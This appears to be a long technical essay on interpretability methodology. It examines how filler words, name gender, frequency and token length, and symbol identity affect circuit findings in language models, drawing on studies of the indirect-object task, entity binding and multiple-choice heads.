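This could matter a great deal for "keys". People give someone the keys to the house, the car or the city, so "the" is a more natural next word after "gave the keys to" than after "gave a drink to". The model might have predicted "the" to complete a common phrase while still ranking the right name above the wrong one. In that case, the object changed the kind of word the model predicted, and the mechanism that chooses between the names may be working normally.

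Other results show that words besides the two names can rank first or close to it. In all ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, "the" is among the full model's three most likely next words, though well behind the right name. When they ran the circuit alone, its most likely next word was "them" in eight of the ten. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) also points out that a positive logit difference doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, since a third token can outscore both names.

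This probably explains much of the disagreement about how well GPT-2 small does the task. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is from a different, easier test.

| Source | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the right name beats the wrong name | 99.3% |
| Munigety | the right name beats the wrong name | 100% |
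| *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* | the right name beats every other token | about 91% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, all objects | the first word is the right name | 79.7% |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, without "keys" | the first word is the right name | 92.5% |

The comparison is rough because the fillers and wordings also differ between these studies. Still, the audit's low overall accuracy comes mostly from one object, "keys", and without it the accuracy is close to the 91% from the other study that required the right name to come first.

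Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model gave on the 42 failed prompts. They released the model's predictions, so counting how many of those words are names would settle whether the model chose the wrong person. Without that count, the result supports the claim that "keys" changes the next word, but not that it makes the model choose the wrong person.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they used the eight objects from the original study, but their list (a drink, the keys, a book, the ball, the gift, a card, the bag and the flowers) shares only "drink" with the list in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which reproduces the original templates. "Keys" wouldn't fit those templates, which put "a" before the object. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that objects the literature treats as interchangeable are not. Their finding is a reason for caution when extending the task to new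 objects, but it doesn't show that the original results averaged over a word that breaks the task.

Besides naming different objects, the phrases in the new list vary in article ("a" or "the"), and two are plural. These differences probably don't explain the result, because none of the other seven objects had a failure rate above 16.2%, including "the ball", which has the same article, and "the flowers", which is also plural. This check requires several objects that share each property.

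### From a filler to a component

The two cases suggest an order of work in which the search for a mechanism comes last.

1. **Enumerate.** Run every combination that the templates allow, and keep the prompts that the model gets wrong. For each prompt, record both the logit difference and the most likely next word, so that a wrong name and a "the" don't end up in the same category. If there are too many combinations, take a random sample. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent prompts are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be, with 95% probability, an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. That is a guarantee about prompts in general. In a sample of this size, each of 100 names would be the subject only about ten times, so comparing names requires a sample with enough prompts for each one.

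2. **Stratify.** Compute the average, the spread and the failure rate for every filler in every slot, including the slots that nobody suspects, and then for pairs of fillers. If there is already a circuit, do the same for the gap between its output and the model's.

3. **Confirm on fresh prompts.** The filler with the worst score in a search will usually look less extreme in a new sample, as "keys" did. Write down the suspected effect and test it on prompts that played no part in finding it. After a full enumeration there are no unused prompts from the same templates, so this means new wordings or the other name order. For Lisa and Katie, the ABBA prompts would be an obvious place to start.

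4. **Look for the component.** Take a prompt that fails and change only the suspect filler, for example from "the keys" to "the ball", so that the model succeeds. Then patch activations from the working prompt into the failing one, one component at a time. A component that restores the right answer carries at least part of the word's effect, which a correlation between a feature and failure can't establish.

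In the last step, comparing circuits found by an automated search on each group of prompts can mislead, because the search method itself can be sensitive to the fillers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes this problem with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance instead of patching each one. Changing only the names in the prompts gave structurally different circuits, and those circuits performed poorly on the task. The circuits might differ because the model handles the names differently, or only because the estimates are unstable. Repeating the search on two random halves of the same group shows how much difference to expect when the fillers aren't the cause.

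## Separating the gender, frequency and token length that a name carries

Breaking down the results by filler can show that one name gives different results from the others, but not why, because names differ in several ways at once. Replacing "John" with "Emilee" in the Mary and John sentence changes the person's gender, swaps a very common name for a rare one and, with many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens before the model processes it), turns one token into two. If a study reports only that it varied the names, any of these differences could explain a changed result, and an unchanged result may mean that two of them had opposite effects that cancelled out.

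### Gender

Gender seems to have no part in the indirect-object task, since the answer is a name that already appears in the text. But GPT-2 small does extract gender from names, because it needs it to predict pronouns. In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues studied prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model completes with "he". They used ACDC, an automated search that deletes connections whose patching barely changes the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the circuit it found, in which information about gender takes roughly this route:

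1. At the name, an attention head in the first layer attends to the name itself.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 (layer number first, then head number) attend back to the name, and the MLP in layer 7 processes what they bring.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and raise the score of the matching pronoun.

MLP layers matter more here than in the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues' published circuit consists only of attention heads, so a gender signal that passed through an MLP layer would fall partly outside it.

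Three years earlier, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had used a form of activation patching to find which parts of GPT-2 produce gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change:

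total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure how much of this passes through a given neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that component to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse". They called the resulting change the indirect effect. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, and effects were larger in larger models.

However, "nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender. Only "nurse" names an occupation, and "man" is a far more common word. A component that responds to either difference could also show up in the results, so this replacement has the same weakness as swapping names.

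Even recent methods give an incomplete account of how a model predicts a gendered pronoun. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a graph of 150 parts to trace why a model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The two largest contributions to "her" in the graph come from different pathways. With only those 150 parts active, the probability of "her" rises from 0.586 to 1.000. When the researchers searched for the worst way to switch the remaining parts on and off, the probability fell to 0.443, so some of the relevant computation lies outside the graph. This is a single prompt, and its gender cue is a noun rather than a name, but it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of replacement for the remaining parts.

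### Does the source of the gender cue change the circuit?

"Mary", "woman", "sister" and "nurse" all make "she" more likely. If the model first converted each into the same gender signal, one circuit could explain all four. Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested this in *GKnow* by finding a separate circuit for each kind of cue. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The table gives their results for pronoun prediction in Llama-3.1-8B.

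| Cue | Example | Edge overlap with the name circuit | Faithfulness of the name circuit on this cue | Faithfulness of this cue's circuit on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mary is nice, isn't" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Explicit gender | "The woman is nice, isn't" | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Gendered noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Stereotyped noun | "The nurse is nice, isn't" | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

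The name circuit works well on "woman" but noticeably less well on "nurse". A researcher who found it using names alone would overstate its range by calling it the circuit for gendered pronouns.

In the bottom row, the circuit for stereotyped nouns shares only 40% of its connections with the name circuit, yet it works on names just as well. This could happen if the circuit for stereotyped nouns is larger and contains most of the name circuit. A low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism for names, and testing the circuits on each other's prompts is more informative.

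The type of answer matters more than the cue. When the model had to complete a prompt like "Mary identifies as" with a gender word instead of a pronoun, the new name circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.49 on stereotyped nouns, and the two circuits shared 8% of their connections. Veloso and Schütze write that circuits found on names transfer worst to other tasks. In their figures for Llama, though, circuits found on explicit gender words and pronouns transfer about equally badly, averaging about 0.58 over the other seven tasks, compared with about 0.60 for the name circuits.

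Their main conclusion is that the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped gender predictions don't separate what a word means from what people tend to assume about it. When they set the top 50 of these neurons to zero in Llama, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. In OLMo-7B the drops were almost equal, at 7.4 and 7.3 percentage points.

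Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in counting "Mary" as factual gender, but acknowledge that this can be inaccurate. A name's link to a gender is statistical, like a stereotype's, and it is weaker for some names than for others. Researchers who use names as a gender cue should record how strong the link is for each name.

### Gender inside the indirect-object circuit

The model could use gender to choose between Mary and John. If an S-inhibition head signalled that the repeated name is a man's, the name movers could attend less to John even if the signal didn't identify which name was repeated. The signal would be useless for Mary and Alice because both are women's names. A dataset with randomly drawn names contains both mixed-gender and same-gender pairs, and an average over the dataset combines them.

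There is some evidence that the circuit carries information about gender. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained sparse autoencoders on each part of the circuit, using a dataset with 216 names. GPT-4 labelled each name as male or female, and an automated procedure compared the features with many possible descriptions, including "the subject is female". Only head 7.3 had a significant number of gender features. It is an S-inhibition head, so its position in the circuit means it could affect the choice. Variengien had also used input-swap experiments to find a head whose groups matched the subject's gender.

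The gender features had little effect on the study's conclusions. Its main description of the activations uses the subject, the indirect object and the order of the names. The researchers also tried adding a vector for each gender, but found no benefit on their tests.

That result is weaker evidence about gender than it seems, because the description already had a separate vector for every name. Suppose the activation for Mary is a "female" vector plus a small correction for Mary. The vector for Mary can be the sum of the two, so a separate gender vector doesn't let the description express anything new. This would be true even if later heads read only gender. To find out whether they read it, a researcher has to change the gender and see whether the output changes.

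A small change to the experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition signal would do this. With the Mary and John sentence as the base, there are two kinds of source to compare:

- In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the repeated name is a man's, like John.
- In "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", the repeated name is in the same position but is a woman's, like Mary.

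If later heads read gender from the signal, the second source should lower the logit difference more than the first; otherwise, the two should lower it by about the same amount. Wang and colleagues drew the unrelated names at random, so the drop of about a third that they measured averages over both kinds of source and is compatible with either outcome. GPT-2 small's behaviour hints that gender matters, since the five names it handles worst as answers when the subject is Lisa are all women's names, but those names may also be alike in age and popularity.

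Features that appear to stand for a single name need a similar check. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on 2,000 indirect-object prompts. For each of the 16 names in the study, at least one feature's average activation differed by 28 units or more depending on whether that name was the indirect object or the subject. A feature that meant "the answer is a woman" could also show this difference for a woman's name such as Mary, because the answer is always a woman when Mary is the indirect object but only sometimes when Mary is the subject. Checking whether the feature also responds to Alice and Emma would separate the two explanations.

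Using equal numbers of men's and women's names doesn't remove the problem. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) tested 6,888 prompts of the form "The man scared the woman because". English speakers tend to explain a scare by something the scarer did, so they expect "he" here and "she" when the nouns are reversed. GPT-2 generally followed such patterns, but its choice of pronoun was at chance when the subject was female and the verb was one like "scare", which people tend to explain by the subject. Averaged over all the verbs, the subject's gender had no significant effect (p = 0.374), but its interaction with the verb's bias towards subject or object did (p < 0.001). An experiment that reported only the average for each gender would have missed this interaction. The study used nouns such as "man" and "sister" rather than names, and it measured only the model's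 behaviour.

### Frequency and familiarity

Language models encounter some names far more often than others in training. In 2021, Wolfe and Caliskan examined American first names in four models, including GPT-2, and found that women's names and the names of non-white groups were less frequent in the training text. The models also represented rarer names more similarly across contexts. The indirect-object task depends heavily on context, because the model has to register that a name has already occurred. Their result is a reason to suspect that models do this less well for rare names, though they didn't test this.

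Research on factual recall provides better evidence that frequency can affect how a model reaches its answer. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Whether a model repeated the city from the prompt or gave the one it had memorised depended strongly on how often the country and the false city appeared in its training data. They also found individual attention heads that promote one answer or the other. By changing the strength of a single head, they could make a model repeat the city from the prompt up to 88% of the time.

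The experiment shows that frequency shifts the balance between two answers and that particular heads can shift it too, but it doesn't show that frequency has its effect through those heads. Establishing that would require patching the heads between prompts with common and rare countries.

Frequency also affects whether a simple mathematical description fits the model. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues studied when a single linear function could turn a model's representation of one item in a relation, such as a country, into a prediction of the other, such as its capital. This usually became possible once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, and about 2,000 times for GPT-J. A researcher who tested only famous examples could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the linear description was general.

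Familiarity may have a more direct effect, because models contain signals for whether a name is known. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models that separate known from unknown people, films, cities and songs. Changing these features could make a chat model refuse a question it could answer, or invent an answer about an unknown entity. The features also disrupted the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt.

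Anthropic described a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features for declining to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress the features for declining. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression. Changing the name therefore changes which parts of the model produce the answer, rather than just weakening the same mechanism.

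These findings concern facts about an entity, but the indirect-object task doesn't require any. The model has to copy a name from the prompt, and it may be able to copy a name it has rarely encountered. Models can continue repeated sequences without recalling any fact about them. Bare first names also differ from the full names of famous people, because "Mary" alone doesn't identify anyone. Whether recognition features affect the copying of first names is an open question, and none of these studies compares the name-copying circuit on common and rare names.

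The frequency of the other words in a sentence also matters. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-2's pronoun choices were closer to the human pattern for more frequent verbs. A name experiment should therefore use the same sentences for every group of names.

### What a single-token filter leaves out

Keeping only one-token names, as Wang and colleagues did, changes which names a study covers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 names, or 4.6%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. One-token names tend to be common, so they cover a much larger share of people than of names.

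The excluded names aren't a random sample. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one gender and one ethnic group, these are the shares that were a single token in at least one tokenizer:

| Group most associated with the name | Single-token share |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.8% |
| Women | 25.7% |
| White, not Hispanic | 47.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 46.4% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 17.6% |
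| White men | 64.8% |
| Black women | 12.1% |

Frequency and length explain only part of the gender and ethnic differences in whether a name is a single token. Nayeem and Rafiei fitted a statistical model that included frequency, number of letters, gender and ethnicity. A one-standard-deviation increase in log frequency multiplied the odds that a name was a single token by 2.94, while a one-standard-deviation increase in number of letters multiplied them by 0.51. With frequency and length held constant, men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's names, and Black people's names had 0.42 times the odds of white people's names.

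A single-token filter therefore changes the mix of gender, ethnicity and frequency along with token length. If a circuit fails on names outside the filter, the extra token is only one possible reason. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) examined demographic associations and token length as separate influences on how a model treats people with different names in a task. They contrast this with Wolfe and Caliskan's earlier study of how the same factors relate to a model's internal representations. Connecting a model's behaviour to its representations requires measuring both on the same names.

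### How far matching can go

Nayeem and Rafiei tried to isolate token length by pairing names. Each of their 200 pairs has one name that is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral models and another that takes two or three tokens in all of them. Both names come from the same one of eight groups, defined by gender and ethnicity. Within each group they chose the 25 pairs with the lowest mismatch:

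mismatch = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in letters| + 1.5 × |difference in ethnic share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The ethnic and gender shares are the proportions of a name's bearers in its most common ethnic group and gender. Suppose two names have the same initial and equal gender shares, but one has 1,000 bearers and the other 800, one is a letter longer, and their ethnic shares are 0.90 and 0.86. Using natural logarithms, the mismatch is 0.22 for frequency, plus 0.25 for length, plus 0.06 for ethnic share, or 0.53.

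They then gave the models short descriptions of applicants or patients, followed by "In one adjective, Emily seems", with the name varied. At an intermediate layer, they converted the activation into probabilities for a fixed list of adjectives and combined these into a score. For example, "excellent" raises a fellowship applicant's score and "inadequate" lowers it. Single-token names scored higher on all four tasks. But when Nayeem and Rafiei computed the same score from the model's final output, most of the differences disappeared or reversed.

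| Task | Gap at the intermediate layer | Gap at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring: competence | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical assessment: concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 |

A positive gap means a higher score for the single-token name. The output gap for fellowships is small enough to be noise, but the other three are too large for that. A difference in representation is poor evidence about behaviour here, because someone with only the intermediate results would predict the wrong direction for hiring and medical assessment.

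The averages also hide large differences between models. The gaps in Qwen3-4B ranged from 0.154 to 0.366, and those in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.002 to 0.026. Within each model, the effect was fairly consistent across names. Gaps measured on half of the pairs predicted most of the average gap on the other half, so a few unusual names can't account for the effect.

But matching names by number of voters doesn't fully control for their frequency in the training text. Tokenizers usually give single tokens to strings that are common in text. If two names are equally common in Florida but only one is a single token, that name has probably appeared more often in writing, perhaps because of a famous person or a fictional character. This higher frequency, rather than the token length, could then cause the difference. Nayeem and Rafiei note that they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in training,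 and they don't claim that token length is the cause.

Their intervention doesn't close this gap either. They pushed the representations of the two names in opposite directions, for example one towards competence and the other away from it. The model's later choice between the names moved as expected in all 200 pairs for Qwen and Llama. This shows that such a direction can affect a choice, but not that an extra token moves the representation far enough along it to do so.

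### Building a crossed set of names

Separating the three properties requires names in every combination of them. With two genders, two frequency bands and two token counts there are eight groups, and a dozen names in each would make 96. The set takes some work to build:

1. Count each name in the model's training text if the text is public, as it is for OLMo. Otherwise use a similar collection of text, and use voter or birth records only as a last resort.
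2. Run every name through the model's own tokenizer, with the space that precedes it in the sentence. A name that is one token in one model may be two in another, and the space can change the result too.
3. Match the groups on number of letters, ethnic association and first letter, as Nayeem and Rafiei did.
4. Remove names that are also ordinary words or places, such as Grace and Austin. This matters most for rare single-token names, because many of them have their own token only because of the other meaning.
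5. Set half of the names in each group aside to confirm whatever the first half suggests.

Some groups may be hard to fill. Dropping a comparison is then better than filling a group with names that differ from the others in something besides gender, frequency or token length.

This invented example shows what crossing the groups achieves. It leaves out gender for simplicity and gives each group's average logit difference and the number of its names in an ordinary list of 100.

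| Names | Number in an ordinary list | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Common, one token | 45 | 4.0 |
| Common, two tokens | 5 | 3.6 |
| Rare, one token | 10 | 3.0 |
| Rare, two tokens | 40 | 1.8 |

In the ordinary list, one-token names average 3.8 and two-token names average 2.0, but this difference of 1.8 partly reflects frequency, because most of the two-token names are also rare. The extra token lowers the average by only 0.4 among common names and by 1.2 among rare names. Weighting common and rare names equally gives an average reduction of 0.8, less than half of the first estimate. Token length and frequency therefore interact. Token length matters much more for rare names, which a single average would hide.

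The same arithmetic works for each property. The effect of gender is the average of four differences between men's and women's names, one for each combination of frequency and token count. The effect of frequency is the average difference between common and rare names of the same gender and token count.

Indirect-object prompts contain two names, and a rare name could cause a different failure in each position. A rare subject might weaken the signal that a name has repeated, while a rare indirect object might be harder for the name-mover heads to copy. To separate these effects, the researcher should vary one name at a time and draw the other from a fixed list of common single-token names. Testing gender also requires comparing same-gender pairs with mixed-gender pairs, while holding the frequency and token count of both names constant.

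Two-token names also complicate the measurement. The usual logit difference compares single tokens, but the first token of "Emilee" could begin several other words. A fairer measure is the probability of the whole name, which is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The simplest solution is to use two-token names only as the subject, keep the answer to one token, and compare the probability the model gives the answer in each group.

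Patching between names of different lengths requires matching positions by role, such as the last token of the repeated name or the last token of the prompt. The extra token also shifts every later token by one position. Wang and colleagues found that longer openings barely affected the S-inhibition signal, so this shift alone probably has little effect on that part of the circuit. But a longer name also increases the distance between the two occurrences of the subject, which they held constant.

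### From a difference between groups to a difference in mechanism

The crossed set shows which property changes behaviour. Finding out whether it also changes the mechanism takes another experiment on the same groups. For frequency, the researcher could take a prompt with common names and replace the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on three kinds of source, all with the names in the same order:

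- the same prompt, as a check that the replacement itself does no damage
- a prompt with different common names
- a prompt with rare names of the same gender and token count

An unrelated name already lowers the logit difference in this experiment, so a drop with rare names doesn't by itself show that rarity matters. The effect of rarity is the extra drop compared with different common names. If there is no extra drop, the S-inhibition signal from rare names works as well as the signal from common ones, and any fault must be elsewhere. An extra drop means that rarity weakens or alters the signal, and a researcher can then repeat the experiment one stage earlier, with the duplicate token and induction heads, to find where the change begins.

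Where behaviour doesn't differ between groups, the experiment is still worth running, because backup heads could be compensating for a weaker signal.

A researcher can test token length more directly by choosing the tokens by hand. "Emily" is normally one token in many models, but the researcher can enter it as two pieces that spell the same word. This changes the token count while keeping the name's gender, ethnic association and popularity the same. But the model has rarely processed "Emily" in that form, so the split name may be unfamiliar even though the whole name is common. If performance doesn't drop, the extra token is probably harmless for that name. If it does, the cause could be the extra token or the unfamiliar split. To tell which, the researcher still has to compare the split name with names that the tokenizer always splits, some common and some rare.

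## Checking whether the model uses a token's role or the token itself

The model may not treat names as interchangeable even when they match on gender, frequency and length. Many explanations make the irrelevance assumption that a mechanism uses only a token's role in the prompt, so a mechanism found with one set of tokens holds for any other. For example, the three-step algorithm for the indirect-object task is supposed to work for any pair of names, and explanations of other tasks refer to "the second option" or "whatever is in box C" rather than to a particular word.

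### Replacing the symbols

To test this assumption, the researcher replaces the symbols with arbitrary ones that have the same roles, then repeats the intervention that supported the explanation. Suppose a component seems to carry the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The options in the base prompt are labelled A, B and C, in that order, and C is correct. The researcher patches the component from two source prompts in which the second option is correct.

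| Labels in the source, in order | Right answer in the source | Result if the component carries the role | Result if it carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, M, T | M | B | M, or no change |
| B, A, C | A | B | A |

The new labels show whether the role is enough to change the answer. The rearranged labels show whether the token also matters, because the source's answer, A, now has a different role in the base prompt. Before patching, the researcher should check that the new labels have the same number of tokens as the old ones and that the model can still do the task with them. If the model can't do the task, a failed intervention is weak evidence about the mechanism.

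Measuring accuracy with new symbols can't replace the intervention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on prompts that showed one example of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary tokens, followed by two new tokens. The model had to add a third to complete the pattern. In some training sets, a share of the tokens appeared only as A or only as B.

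One test of whether a model used roles was to change its activations at the last token of the example, subtracting the average for one role and adding the average for the other. A model that relies on roles should then follow the opposite pattern. This happened on 98% of prompts when every token could fill either role in training, but almost never when each token had a fixed role. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts was close to perfect in both cases. In a more revealing test, which reversed the fixed roles at test time, models trained with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, but models with larger vocabularies still did well.

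### Binding people and objects

To use the sentence "The rose is in box C and the key is in box D", a model has to connect the rose with C and the key with D, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds the same abstract marker, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. To find what is in box C, the model retrieves the object with box C's marker. The markers depend on the order of the pairs, not on the words in them.

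Their main experiment gave LLaMA-30B sentences stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. They estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand should exchange the markers, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' markers as well made the pairs match again and restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

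They also tried a demanding version of the symbol-replacement test, using markers from other tasks. With three people and countries, where chance accuracy was 33%, they erased the markers and added replacements. Accuracy was 88% with markers from the same task, 80% with markers from sentences about food, 71% with markers from sentences about coloured shapes, and 31% with random replacements. The markers therefore carry over to quite different words, though not perfectly.

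These lists had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that order alone explained the results poorly. They patched between prompts like these:

- Base: "Mia loves figs, Leo loves rice, Zoe loves soup, Sam loves cake. What does Sam love?"
- Source: "Leo loves figs, Mia loves soup, Zoe loves rice, Sam loves cake. What does Mia love?"

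They replaced the activation at the last token, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Each of three possible mechanisms would produce a different answer, and the answer would stay "cake" if the intervention had no effect.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place of the group in the list (second) | rice |
| Lexical | the word in the question (Mia) | figs |
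| Reflexive | a pointer to the source's answer (soup) | soup |

The reflexive mechanism exists because these models can only attend to earlier text. When a model processes "Mia" in "Mia loves soup", it hasn't reached "soup", so the activation at "Mia" can't contain what she loves. To answer "Who loves soup?", the model copies a pointer to "Mia" forward to "soup", and later follows it back. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the patch carried a pointer rather than the answer itself by testing cases where the source's answer didn't appear in the base prompt. The patch no longer made the model produce that answer, but patching one layer later, after retrieval, did.

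In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers it didn't explain came from neighbouring groups, as if the model encoded position only roughly. The other two mechanisms contributed more in the middle, depending on where the answer stood within its group.

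To measure each mechanism's contribution, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the model's probabilities after patching, then removed one mechanism at a time. The scores below are for Gemma 2 2B on sentences about musicians, each with a person, a genre and an instrument. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Place of the answer in its group | All three | Without positional | Without lexical | Without reflexive | Exact position only |
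|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Last | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The lexical mechanism matters most when the answer comes last, and the reflexive one matters most when the answer comes first. Giving every group the same probability scores 0.50 on average, and exact position alone scores lower. A blurred position, which also gives some probability to neighbouring groups, scores 0.76 on average without the other two mechanisms. The older account does poorly on long lists in large part because it assumes that the model uses an exact position.

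These scores come from prompts designed so that the mechanisms point to different answers. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer. In ordinary text all three point to the same answer, so accuracy doesn't reveal that there is more than one mechanism.

The choice of replacement words can hide two of the mechanisms. When the source's question or answer used a word missing from the base prompt, the model relied on position instead. An experiment that used only new words would have found only the positional mechanism and seemed to confirm that words don't matter, so the symbol-replacement test also needs symbols from the base prompt in rearranged roles.

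Later work fits this account. Rai and colleagues used only questions about the first entity in a list to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity, so researchers can't assume that position in the list is irrelevant. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) supports the role-based part of the account, since it describes an order-of-mention signal that carries over to new contexts. The signals for neighbouring positions lie close together in the middle of a list, which would explain the blur.

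### Answer letters in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions seem ideal for a role-based mechanism, since the letters only mark the options. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, answers exam questions with options A to D. They found a group of what they called "correct letter" heads, attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's letter and raise that letter's score.

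An attention head compares a query, computed at one position, with a key at each earlier position. It then copies information, called the value, from the positions that match best. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four separate clusters, and the query for each right answer pointed towards the matching cluster. A natural reading is that the keys encode "first item", "second item" and so on.

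They tested this reading by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced the letters with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, patching the three-dimensional queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The new keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were weaker, which suggests that the heads combine a general sense of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The general part can't just be the token's place in the text, because patching worked between questions of different lengths.

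Random letters are also unusual labels, and Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen far fewer lists labelled X, P, B, G in training. If so, unfamiliarity could weaken a position signal that doesn't depend on the letters themselves. The result for numbers is harder to interpret. Chinchilla did the task poorly with options labelled 1 to 4, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. This shows a limit of the heads, but not how the model would handle numbers if it were good at them.

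An attention head can use a token's role to find it and still need the token's identity to copy it. The values in these heads appear to encode which letter is present, and a compressed version built using the labels A to D worked badly with other labels. Both findings are compatible with a role-based account, which concerns only how the head selects which token to attend to.

Feng and Steinhardt found a clearer exception in Tulu-13B, which had to classify film reviews using labels listed before the review. In one prompt C meant "Negative" and A meant "Positive", and in the other the labels were swapped. Copying only the activations at the end of each line from one prompt to the other almost completely switched the model's answers. If the model had used abstract markers, the activations at "Negative" and "Positive" would have been the same in both prompts, because the words and their order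 were the same. The copied activations must therefore have contained the label itself. The model might still handle other labels well this way, but abstract markers would be the wrong explanation.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studies Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, and identifies four heads that consistently singled out one option's label whichever set of labels the options had. The size of the effect varied with the set, but the mechanism appears to be shared. However, the method kept only heads that ranked in the top ten for every set, so it would have excluded any head that worked with just one.

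### Option letters in steering vectors

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 behaviours on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each prompt offered two options, one of which showed the behaviour. They computed the vector as

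steering vector = average of (activation at the letter of the option with the behaviour − activation at the letter of the other option)

They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its normal size, and measured the logit difference between the two letters. Steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

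Tan and colleagues made A the option with the behaviour in half of the training examples and B in the other half. They also balanced "Yes" and "No" for behaviours with yes-or-no answers. If the difference between two activations were a fixed concept direction plus or minus a fixed letter direction, the letter direction would cancel out of the average. The vector should then work equally well whichever letter marked the behaviour.

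For some behaviours, much of the variation in steerability between prompts was explained by which letter or yes-or-no answer marked the behaviour. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", but whether A or B worked better depended on the behaviour. For willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, steering worked better when B marked the behaviour. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts, though the option tokens don't account for all of these failures.

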